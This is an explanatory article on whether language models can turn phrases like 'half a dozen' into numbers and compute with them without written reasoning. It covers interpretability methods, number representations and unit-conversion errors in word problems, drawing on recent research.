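# Whether language models can use a quantity such as "half a dozen" from the first word of an answer

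## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model can have a piece of knowledge, such as the meaning of "half a dozen", without being able to use it from the first word of an answer. For example, it may correctly convert half a dozen to six and add six and seven when asked separately, but get a question that requires both steps wrong if it has to answer immediately. The same model may get the question right if it can write down the conversion first.

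If a model is asked "What is half a dozen plus seven?" and answers immediately, it writes only "13" or a wrong number. If it uses written reasoning (chain of thought), it might write "half a dozen is 6" and then "6 + 7 = 13" before giving its answer. The sum is so easy that the strongest models of late 2026 very probably get it right either way. It is a good example because an experimenter can test each part of it separately.

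### One pass through the model

The model receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Half a dozen" is probably three tokens. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it in a fixed series of stages called layers. Before the first layer, the hidden state at "dozen" encodes little beyond the word itself. Each layer adds information, either by computing on that position alone or by copying from earlier positions, which is called attention. The early layers can therefore combine "half", "a" and "dozen" into a representation of the whole phrase.

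After the last layer, the model converts the state at the end of the question into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores. A run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then appends the new token to the text and runs again on the longer text, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It generates text from left to right and never revises earlier tokens.

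An immediate answer therefore has to come out of a single pass, in which one layer converts "half a dozen" to six and a later layer adds the seven. A transformer executes a fixed number of serial steps per pass, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, so it cannot solve inherently sequential problems unless it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Between one written token and the next, the smallest model can carry out at most about 4,500 elementary operations in sequence, and the largest about 11,700. A trained model may use far less than its limit, but a conversion followed by an addition requires only a short sequence of operations.

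Large models can work through two steps without writing them out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy out a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on the value of 3² − 2. The experimenters decoded the model's layers partway through the word "crookedly". Early layers gave "arithmetic" and "math", middle layers gave "nine", later layers gave "seven", and the last few gave the rest of "crookedly". This was one illustrative prompt, but over many trials the target value appeared in a substantial fraction of cases, and more often in larger models.

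### Two meanings of "later"

Suppose that in a weaker model the six emerges only at layer 30 of 40, while layers 15 to 25 are the ones that do addition well (these numbers are invented). The model then has the six, but the layers that do addition well cannot use it. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two routes for information in a standard transformer. Attention carries it from a state at one layer up to the next layer, at the same position or any later one. The only route downward is the token that the model writes, which enters the next pass at the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that token carries at most about 17 bits.

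The words after "dozen" give the model more positions in which to work, but no way to pass a result from a later layer back to an earlier one. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) explains that even when every layer has finished its work at one position, an early layer at the next position can read only what formed at its own depth. Writing "6" avoids this limit because the token enters at the first layer, exactly as if the user had typed it, and all the layers can then be used for the addition.

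Tirosh and colleagues also measured how much the missing route can limit a model. They trained transformers with only two layers to apply a series of reshufflings to five objects and report the final order. Even with eight times the basic amount of training, the model could handle at most six reshufflings and did no better than chance at twelve or more. A two-layer model that also fed its output distribution back into its first layer solved all the twelve-step sequences. This establishes that the bottleneck is real, but the toy task is much more sequential than half a dozen plus seven, so the result doesn't show that the bottleneck causes errors in the easier case.

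"The model only gets the six later" can mean later in the layers or later in the text. In the first sense, the six turns up at a late layer, such as layer 30, of the pass that must already produce the answer. In the second, no layer produces a usable six until the model has written a few words, such as "half a dozen is". A six can be late in one sense and not the other. It can form at layer 30 before the model has written any of the answer, or it can form only after some writing but appear in the early layers of that later pass.

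The claim applies to standard transformers that answer without a preamble. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to designs it doesn't cover, including recurrent networks and models that feed a hidden state back to the input instead of a written token. Many commercial models also reason out of sight before they reply, so even a short reply from one of them isn't an immediate answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 1,800 reasoning tokens before each answer in a set of counting tests. An experimenter has to switch this reasoning off for the comparison to be valid.

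### Three explanations for a wrong answer

A model might answer "15" to the question about half a dozen for three broad reasons. It may never have stored the fact that half a dozen is six. It may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it for this question. Or it may have retrieved the six but not used it in the sum.

A model that lacks a fact and a model that fails to retrieve it can give the same wrong answer, but a suitable set of questions can distinguish the two cases. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that preceded it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed there. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four free-standing questions about it, in two phrasings and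 in both directions (from subject to object and back). "Could answer" meant getting more than half of the gradable responses right, out of eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Many of these facts are obscure, whereas "half a dozen" is a common phrase, so retrieval should fail much less often for it. Testers can still use the same method, asking for the conversion in several ways before concluding that the model lacks it.

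Retrieval without use is harder to establish because it requires examining the model's internal states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that these states can contain the correct value even when the model writes another. On trials where a model had picked the wrong value from among competing candidates, a simple classifier trained on the final-layer states still identified the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

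This can happen because the value arrives too late, because a rival answer outweighs it, or because the hidden state holds it in a form that the next step cannot use. The Claude experiments bear on the last possibility. The experimenters split a concept's representation into a part that lines up with words the model is disposed to produce and a remainder, then swapped each part for the corresponding part of another concept. The word-related part made up only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, with both swaps scaled to the same size. *J-Space*, a commentary on that work, concludes that a model can have two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning. A model could therefore process "half a dozen" well enough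 to continue a recipe but be unable to use it in a sum.

Writing out the steps does not help a model that lacks the fact, because it would write a wrong conversion. It can help a model that has the fact but fails to retrieve it or fails to use it. If writing out the steps improves the answers, the model therefore has the fact, but either of the other two failures could explain the original errors.

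### The conditional gap

The natural measure is the difference in accuracy between written reasoning and an immediate answer, on those items only whose parts the model gets right separately. This is the conditional gap. If *S* is the set of such items,

conditional gap = accuracy on *S* with written reasoning − accuracy on *S* with an immediate answer.

In an example with invented numbers, an experimenter writes 200 items like the half-dozen question. The experimenter first tests each conversion ("How many is half a dozen?") and each plain sum ("6 + 7") separately, always asking for an immediate answer. The model gets both right on 186 items. The experimenter drops the other 14, because the model could fail the full question on those simply by not knowing the conversion or the sum. Of the 186 full questions, the model answers 130 correctly (69.9%) when it must answer immediately and 182 (97.8%)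 when it can reason in writing first. At least 52 questions therefore went from wrong to right because the model wrote something first. With 186 items, chance variation could move the 28-point gap by about seven points either way, so the gap would be well beyond noise.

The conditional gap is close to an older measure, the "compositionality gap", which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. The older measure is the share of items on which a model gets both steps right but the combination wrong. Here that is 56 of the 186 items above, or 30.1%. This is slightly higher than the conditional gap because it includes the four items that the model also missed with written steps.

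In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured this gap in more recent models. One of their tasks resembles the half-dozen question: the model must read "one hundred and forty-eight" as 148 and double it to get 296. Averaged over four other tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini. These models are old by the standards of late 2026. The prompts also gave ten examples and no instructions, so some failures may have occurred because the model didn't work out what the task was. Because GPT-4o and o4-mini are different models, isolating the effect of writing would require testing the same model with and without writing before it answers.

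Even a large conditional gap does not show that the phrase "half a dozen" is to blame. For that one needs control questions, all with immediate answers:

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What is 6 + 7? | 13 | the addition alone |
| What is six plus seven? | 13 | addition with number words |
| What is half a dozen plus seven? | 13 | addition with a common phrase to convert |
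| What is a third of a gross plus seven? | 55 | addition with a rare phrase to convert |

The "six" control is important because writing numbers as words can by itself lower a model's accuracy. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English number words and 6.8% in Italian ones. The sums had two or three terms of two or three digits, so they were much harder than six plus seven, and the models were all base models, which had not been trained as assistants. Still, the 51-point drop from spelling alone in English is larger than the invented gap above. If a model scored 72% on sums with "six" and 70% on sums with "half a dozen", converting "half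 a dozen" to six would account for almost none of its errors.

The rare phrase, "a third of a gross", guards against the opposite mistake of crediting the model with a conversion it didn't make. "Half a dozen" is common enough that a model might have a shortcut from the phrase to the answer, without working out that the phrase means six. Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of such shortcuts in Llama 3 (3B). When the model correctly went from a film to its director's birth year, they could not detect the director's name in any layer. Few texts are likely to add seven to a third of a gross, so a correct immediate answer is better evidence that the model converted the phrase and then added. The phrase is harder to convert (a gross is 144, and a third of it is 48), so the model must first show that it can give "48" immediately.

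The written version puts the six where the first layer can use it, but the written steps also lengthen the text, which gives the model more positions to compute in. Padding the immediate version with irrelevant text of the same length separates the two effects.

### Looking inside the model

To tell failed retrieval from failed use, researchers examine the hidden states, mostly with one of three tools.

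A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a piece of information out of a model's hidden states. One could collect the states at the last word of many quantity phrases, train a probe to predict the number, and see at which layer it begins to find six at "dozen". Success would show that the information is there in readable form, but not that the model uses it. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing, and the probe may compute the number itself. The 2nd problem is acute with fixed phrases, because a probe trained on "half a dozen" can output 6 from any state that identifies those words, whether or not the model ever made the conversion. Researchers should therefore test the probe on phrases that were absent from its training. A common further check is to train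 a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. If the difference is small, the real probe's success may owe more to its own capacity than to the model.

A probe's failure to find an answer also proves little. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of that study's 72 combinations of task and model, certain internal vectors steered the output even though a two-layer probe and two other decoding methods all failed to find the answer.

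The logit lens needs no training. It takes the model's final step, which turns a hidden state into scores for the next token, and applies it to hidden states from intermediate layers. This gives a ranked list of tokens for each layer, so one can look for the layer at which "six" rises towards the top. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the lists converge fairly steadily on the model's final prediction.

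States in the early layers need not have the format that the final step expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, for two small models, the top word was often just the input word in more than half the layers. The tuned lens corrects for the format with a trained conversion for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that very frequent tokens dominate the early layers even with that correction. An early list without "six" is therefore weak evidence that the six is missing. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information the model relies on may never rank high, and that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked word, so a "six" at the top is not conclusive either. In the Claude experiments, the tuned lens also tended to skip ahead to the final output, which here would mean showing "13" instead of "six".

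Patching tests cause and effect directly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard form, in which one overwrites some of the model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, then checks the output. For example, one could run the model on "What is half a gross plus seven?", where the answer is 79, save the state at "gross" at some layer, and then run the half-dozen question with that state in place of the one at "dozen". If the answer changes from 13 to 79, the model was using what the state contained.

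A move to 79 does not yet show that the swapped state contained the number. At an early layer, the state may contain little more than the word "gross", which later layers then convert to a number. Repeating the swap layer by layer helps, because replacing the state at "dozen" stops having an effect once other positions have received the relevant information from it. The layer at which the effect fades therefore indicates when the information moved.

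Results vary with the pair of questions that the experimenter contrasts, as *Information Flow Routes* (2024) notes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that different metrics and ways of disturbing the input could lead to different conclusions. It suggests that some disturbances may push a model into states it would never otherwise enter.

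Probing and patching work best together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends treating a probe's finding as a hypothesis and then intervening on exactly what the probe reads. In the example, this means swapping only the component of the hidden state from which the probe infers the number. If the answer changes to match the swapped-in number, the model uses that component. If the answer stays at 13, the model may not use the component, or it may hold a second copy of the six elsewhere.

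## How a model reads "half a dozen" as one unit

A language model can represent "half a dozen" as six only at the word "dozen" or later. At "half", the phrase could still become "half a mile" or "half a loaf", and the model's state there receives no information from later words. Researchers call this merging of several tokens into one representation detokenization. They have studied it mainly in words that a model's vocabulary splits into pieces and in names such as "Star Wars", so applying it to quantities is largely inference.

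### From several tokens to one representation

Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. When a model reads "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness", attention first brings information about the earlier pieces to the position of "appiness". The feed-forward parts then turn this combined information into a representation of the whole word.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, traced both steps in Meta's Llama 2 (7B), which has 32 layers. In two-token words, attention from the second token to the first was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. To find out when the last token stands for the whole word, they inserted its hidden state from a given layer into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word in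 64% of cases, although it had never received such a state as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the word.

When a merge fails, the model also loses what it learned about the word. Kaplan and colleagues split country names into two pieces and asked Llama 2 for the capitals. It got 88% right, compared with 95% for intact names. Accuracy fell to 41% when they deleted the feed-forward updates that carried the country's name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. Deleting the same number of updates at random left accuracy at 74%. If "half a dozen" works the same way, the model would lose the six before it began any addition if the merge failed.

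As a model combines several tokens into one unit, information about the individual tokens fades. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 2 (7B) and Llama 3 (8B, 2024) to identify the token at a position, the three tokens before it and the next one. They then applied the probes to factual prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama 2. At the last token of the subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy in identifying both "Wars" and "Star" fell quickly in the early layers, which didn't happen at other kinds of token. Words made of several tokens showed the same pattern.

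Feucht and colleagues turned this fading into a score for how strongly a model treats a sequence as a unit. The score uses the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probes give to the correct token. For "half a dozen", read as three tokens, it would be

score = (*D* + *I* − *O*) / 7.

*D* is the drop for "dozen" at its own position. *I* is the sum of the drops for "half" as read from "a" and for "half" and "a" as read from "dozen". *O* is the sum of the three drops for words before the phrase, because drops there as well would mean that the effect isn't specific to the phrase. High-scoring sequences in Llama 3 included "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", so the effect is not limited to split words. But the method recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in its test articles, so a low score is weak evidence that a phrase isn't read as one unit.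 Feucht and colleagues also left number and quantity phrases out of their tests on named entities, because they thought that models might merge such phrases differently.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to locate the merging more exactly. They took words that Llama 2 normally reads as one token and forced it to read them in two pieces. They judged each merge by how similar the last piece's state was to the intact word's state at layer 30. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or". They then copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, one layer at a time. Over 6,409 such pairs, a copy from layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) moved the result 53% of the way to the other word, the largest effect of any single component. In pairs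 that shared their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", the feed-forward part of the same layer had an effect of the same size.

The same two steps occurred in all 12 models tested, which had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Models that encode positions by rotation, as Llama does, had most of the necessary information at the last piece within one to five layers. Older designs that learn a separate code for each position needed five to ten layers. Longer words took more layers, though not in proportion. In Llama 2, two-piece words took until layer 2, three-piece words until layer 5 and six-piece words until layer 6.

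The experiments give different results for the same model (layer 2, layers 5 to 7 and layer 9) because they measure different things. Patching finds the point at which the last position has received enough information for later layers to finish the word, whereas the repetition test requires a finished word. Layer 9 is where Feucht and colleagues chose to take their second reading, after most of the fading. In all three cases, more than two thirds of Llama 2's layers remain for further work, so if "half a dozen" merges like a three-piece word, late merging is unlikely to be why a model fails at adding seven.

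Busigin and Pinter tried the same layer-1 patch on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where it had an effect of only 6.2%, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. "Half a dozen" also consists of ordinary words, but "half" changes the meaning of "dozen" far more than "the" changes the meaning of "cat", so the phrase could behave like either kind of sequence. Their measure can't settle this because it needs a single token for the whole phrase as a reference, and "half a dozen" has none.

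### What form the number takes

Recognising the phrase does not yet give the model a number that it can add. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models hold a number largely as separate digits. Their probes looked for each digit *d* as a point on a circle,

(cos(2π*d*/10), sin(2π*d*/10)),

so that 0 to 9 lie 36 degrees apart and 9 is next to 0. Six is at 216 degrees. From layer 3 onwards, these probes recovered every digit of unseen numbers up to 2,000 in 91% of cases for Llama 3 (8B) and 92% for Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases.

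Llama 3's mistakes are also consistent with a digit code. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if a single digit had gone wrong. Levy and Geva tested the code directly by moving one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle in prompts such as "375 + 0 =". This should change the digit by five, turning 375 into 325. The model wrote exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random number would be correct in 0.1% of cases, so the model does use the digit code, though probably not exclusively.

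In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) reached the seemingly opposite result that models represent whole values very precisely. They examined the vectors that represent the tokens "0" to "999" at the input to a model's first layer. A probe built from waves of many different lengths read the values almost perfectly in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, including values the probe had not been trained on. The exception was OLMo 2 (32B), but it got only 0.05% of simple additions wrong, so a model can add well without this wave pattern. In a follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that the wave patterns of different model families are broadly interchangeable.

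The two results conflict less than they seem to. On one circle with 2,000 positions, neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. Several waves together can determine the value exactly, and a wave that repeats every ten numbers is equivalent to a circle for the units digit. Levy and Geva's whole-number probe may therefore have failed because it used a single circle, not because the value was missing.

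Whether a model represents a number by its digits or by its value matters less for half a dozen, because six is a single digit, than for a third of a gross, which is 48. If the model represents 48 as a 4 and an 8, a mistake in adding seven should tend to produce 45 or 65 instead of 55. If it represents 48 as a position on a scale, 54 or 56 would be more likely.

"Half a dozen" has no input vector of its own, so the model must work out the value six in its layers. The closest evidence is a small test by Levy and Geva, who applied probes trained only on numerals to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3. Accuracy peaked at 68.6% at layer 14 of 32, so number words come to share at least part of the code for numerals. If "half a dozen" does too, its value might be easiest to read near the middle of the model, well after the model has combined the words. None of these studies tested such a phrase.

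How a model represents a number also depends on what the sentence is about. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that six models rated the similarity of numbers partly by quantity and partly by their characters, as a person might read 911 as a telephone number rather than a quantity. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. In Qwen2.5-Math, an open model from 2024, the main directions along which the numbers' representations varied in one task usually accounted for less than a fifth of their variation in another. Digits and number words also occupied separate regions.

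Yet the numbers kept much the same relative arrangement across tasks, and after linear transformations most pairs of tasks correlated at 0.80 to 0.90. (High correlations can easily arise with nine numbers in five sentences per task.) The six in "half a dozen eggs" might therefore need to be converted before the layers that do addition can use it. If that conversion failed, the model would retrieve the value but be unable to use it. Hu and colleagues did not test whether this ever happens.

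### Recalled as a phrase or computed from its parts

A model could get six from "half a dozen" by recalling the value of the whole phrase, or by retrieving twelve for "dozen" and halving it. Linguists face a similar question with set phrases. *CoAM* (2024), a corpus of multiword expressions, gives "traffic light" as an example of an established phrase whose meaning people can still partly infer. "Half a dozen" is just as established, and its meaning follows entirely from its parts.

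To compute the value, the model must supply an operation that the words leave out. Number words often omit operations. "Twenty-nine" means 20 + 9, the Bengali word for 29 means 30 − 1, and Birom, a Nigerian language, expresses it as 2 × 12 + 5. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could infer such operations. They took ten number puzzles from linguistics olympiads, each about a different language, and replaced the number words with letters or invented words. One version left the operations unmarked, as in "A B". Others marked them with a familiar sign ("A + B"), an unfamiliar symbol or an invented word.

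OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, solved nearly all the puzzles when they contained familiar signs for the operations, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also improved greatly. Neither solved the puzzles consistently without those signs. Unfamiliar markers didn't reliably help, so the models needed to know which operation joined the parts, not just that there was one. When the operations were unmarked, telling o1-mini the name of the language helped more than explaining that numbers can contain hidden addition or multiplication, which suggests it drew on stored knowledge of particular number systems. In simpler constructed puzzles, GPT-4 and o1-mini could handle unusual bases, reversed digit order and subtraction when each was the only complication.

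The strongest models have since overcome this weakness. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six systems of number names, gave Anthropic's Claude models a few dozen examples of each and asked for the names of 500 other numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the systems, and its apparent errors in the other two came from a bug in the test's grammar. Small models may still lag far behind. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) reports a gold-medal score for Opus 4.8 on the 2026 linguistics olympiad, while the two small systems that the jury graded scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants, though that olympiad had no number puzzle.

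These experiments are only indirect evidence about "half a dozen", because the models had to work out an unknown system and could reason before answering. "Half a dozen" is familiar English, and an immediate answer allows no written steps. Still, a model that struggles to infer unmarked operations even with time to reason is more likely to have recalled that "half a dozen" means six than to have computed it. For Opus 4.8, the puzzles are no longer evidence for either explanation.

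The frequency of "half a dozen" also suggests that models recall its value directly. The phrase appears in recipes, news reports and novels, often close to the number itself, so a model has many chances during training to store the whole phrase with its value. For the rare "a third of a gross", the model probably has to retrieve, divide and then add, which takes three sequential steps, compared with two for a recalled "half a dozen". A model could therefore pass the common version and fail the rare one even if it has stored the value of a gross. For the same reason, tests of multi-step recall have to exclude phrases that a model recalls as one unit.

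A model that recalls "half a dozen" as a stored phrase may treat it as a vague small number rather than exactly six, because people often use it loosely for "a few". Understanding a phrase also does not guarantee that a model can combine it with something else. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) reports that models could generalise the meaning of a new expression after seeing it used once, but only human speakers could reason about two such expressions together.

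Patching could show whether a model computes the value of "half a dozen" or recalls it. A probe alone could not, because the word "dozen" may call up the twelve in both cases. An experimenter would find the component of the state at "dozen" that encodes twelve and replace it with the one for twenty, the value of "score". The model should then answer "What is half a dozen plus seven?" with 17 if it halves the unit, but still with 13 if it recalls the value of the whole phrase. For "a third of a gross", replacing 144 with 60 should change the answer from 55 to 27 if, as expected, the model computes the value.

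## Dozens and units in written solutions to word problems

A model that writes out its solution can write down a converted number before using it, so it should not matter if the number forms in too late a layer. But models still mishandle quantities in written solutions. In the clearest published example, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly worked out that someone could bake two and a half dozen cookies, then discarded the half dozen.

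### GPT-4 and the half-dozen cookies

The example comes from *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether models that solve a problem can also solve a close variant of it. The test contains eight variants of each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. GPT-4 got 93.3% of the original questions right and 85.6% of the variants.

In one original question, two cups of flour make a dozen cookies, and Carla bakes 36 cookies today and 30 tomorrow. GPT-4 correctly answered that she needs 11 cups. The variant reverses the question: Carla has 11 cups and bakes 36 cookies today, so how many can she bake tomorrow? In outline, GPT-4's solution was:

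1. 36 cookies are 3 dozen, which take 2 × 3 = 6 cups.
2. That leaves 11 − 6 = 5 cups.
3. Five cups make 5 / 2 = 2.5 dozen.
4. There can't be half a dozen cookies, so round down to 2 dozen.
5. 2 × 12 = 24 cookies.

The right answer is 2.5 × 12 = 30, and only step 4 is wrong. GPT-4 converted cookies to dozens in step 1 and dozens to cookies in step 5, so it could use the fact that a dozen is twelve in both directions. In step 4 it rounded 2.5 dozen down, as if a dozen were indivisible. Rounding down would have been correct for 2.5 cookies or 2.5 buses, and solutions to word problems often do it. GPT-4 may have followed that pattern even though the 2.5 counted dozens.

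GPT-4 wrote "half a dozen" but did not write that this meant six cookies. A model that writes such a phrase still has to convert it to a number, so writing the phrase doesn't have the same effect as writing its value.

Something similar can happen with money. In *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025), almost all the tested models solved a problem about filling a 120-cubic-foot pool at 0.1 US dollars per cubic foot. When the price was 0.1 Haitian gourdes instead, models skipped the decimal or rounded it. In both cases, a bias toward whole numbers seems to have caused errors in arithmetic that the models could otherwise do.

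One printed error is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. Li and colleagues scored only final answers, because they had no reliable way to score the steps, and they did not investigate why models failed. No published study appears to have systematically tested "half a dozen", "a fortnight" or similar phrases in calculations.

Small changes to the cookie problem would help find the cause of the error. If the error disappears when the recipe makes "12 cookies" instead of "a dozen", the word "dozen" probably triggers the rounding. If Carla has 12 cups of flour, the answer is exactly three dozen, so a model that still fails probably has trouble with the reversed question. If two cups make one giant cookie and five cups are left, the model should round 2.5 down to 2. If a model rounds there but not in the original problem, its rounding depends on what the number counts.

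### Wrong, omitted and ignored conversions

A model can mishandle a conversion in a written solution in three ways. In a wrong conversion, it uses a false value, for example by overlooking that a decimetre is ten centimetres. In an omitted conversion, it calculates with a quantity it should have converted first, as when it compares 110 cm with 1.2 m by comparing 110 with 1.2. In an ignored conversion, it writes the correct value but later leaves it out or misuses it.

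The cookie error is best described as an omitted conversion, since GPT-4 converted the two whole dozens but not the remaining half. Li and colleagues give another example from SEGO-13B, a mathematics model that answers by writing a short program. Paul has 80 marbles and loses "1/4 of his marbles". The program subtracted a quarter of 80 and correctly returned 60. When the question gave the loss as "0.25 of his total marbles", the program subtracted 0.25 without first converting it to a number of marbles, which leaves 79.75.

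*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) lists errors that resemble ignored conversions. In one solution, a model calculated that a harvest included 100 kg of guavas but left them out of the final sum. Models also misread the units of their own intermediate results, such as a figure of 42 pills per week.

The three errors have different causes. If the model converts incorrectly, it may lack the fact or have failed to retrieve it. If it doesn't convert at all, it may simply not have been prompted to, and asking for the answer in single cookies might be enough to fix the error. If it writes the conversion but doesn't use it, the error can't be due to the value forming too late, because the value is already in the text.

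A problem can also mention dozens without requiring any conversion to units. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) shows a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's solution to a problem about baked goods priced by the dozen. The model correctly found the costs of three, two and six dozen items ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $734 instead of $694. A grader who looked only at the final answer might have wrongly concluded that the model had mishandled the dozens.

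Models also differ in whether they detect a missing conversion in a solution that someone else began. In an experiment in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), the supplied first steps gave a duration as 10,800 seconds, although the problem asked for minutes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the mismatch, recalculated the duration as 180 minutes and answered correctly. OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o mini did not correct the unit. These are two illustrative cases. Many other questions in the experiment did not specify a unit, so keeping the supplied one was not always wrong.

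### Conversions alone and inside problems

An early attempt to measure conversion separately from the rest of a problem came from Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *NUMCoT*. They tested seven models, all now very old, of which the strongest was the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The numerals ranged from zero to a trillion. Some had short names despite their length, such as 6,000,001, where the final 1 made it less likely that a model had memorised the number. Others were random integers, fractions or decimals. The unit questions had three levels of difficulty:

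- converting one unit to another (856 grams to milligrams);
- combining two units first (738 seconds and 5 milliseconds, in milliseconds);
- combining units, adding and converting back (4 days 387 hours plus 81 days, in days and hours).

Asking ChatGPT to reason in writing, with the words "Let's think step by step", lowered its accuracy from 100% to 68% when it converted the English names of random integers into digits. The other six models also did worse when asked to reason. On the English unit questions, asking for reasoning raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 48.0% to 77.3%.

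Xu and colleagues suggest that written steps mainly help with complex tasks, and that in simple ones the longer text only adds opportunities for error. That fits the results, since most of the unit questions require several operations in sequence. But the prompts that didn't ask for reasoning ended in "Answer:" and didn't forbid written steps, so the 29-point improvement on units doesn't exactly measure what the model gained from writing.

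The results of Xu and colleagues mostly contradict another of their conclusions, that models struggle to remember conversion factors. They gave the models worked examples with written steps, and in a second condition added a list of the factors, such as 1 metre = 10 decimetres. If the models had mainly lacked the factors, the list should have helped. Yet in English, all seven models did slightly worse with it, and ChatGPT fell from 79.7% to 76.0%. In Chinese, three improved and four did worse. The differences are small and each model answered each question only once, so the list may have had no real effect. The models probably struggled mainly with choosing the right factor or calculating with it.

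The study does not directly compare a conversion on its own with the same conversion inside a word problem. Its closest comparison is between two sets of problems. Without a request to reason, ChatGPT solved 83.8% of ordinary school problems in Chinese and 5.5% of problems from ancient Chinese mathematics books, translated into modern Chinese. With the request, it solved 9.0% of the ancient problems. In one of these, the solver must calculate the area of a field, 2,304 square paces, and convert it to 9 *mu* and 144 paces, at 240 paces to the *mu*.

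Such problems also contain numbers written in characters, difficult fractions and obsolete units, any of which could account for the errors. Adding the ancient conversion factors to the prompt with worked examples raised ChatGPT's accuracy only from 5.5% to 8.0%, so not knowing the units was at most a small part of the difficulty.

### Recent tests of separate skills

*PyraMathBench* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers much stronger models. It breaks 7,404 word problems down into 32,505 questions and scores number conversion, unit conversion and whole problems separately. All the models could reason in writing. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a numerical answer off by 1% or more gets 0.

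| Model | Whole problems | Number conversion | Unit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.8 | 69.8 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 93.1 | 81.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 92.1 | 83.8 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 91.1 | 80.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 72.3 | 72.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7B) | 82.5 | 9.7 | 3.5 |

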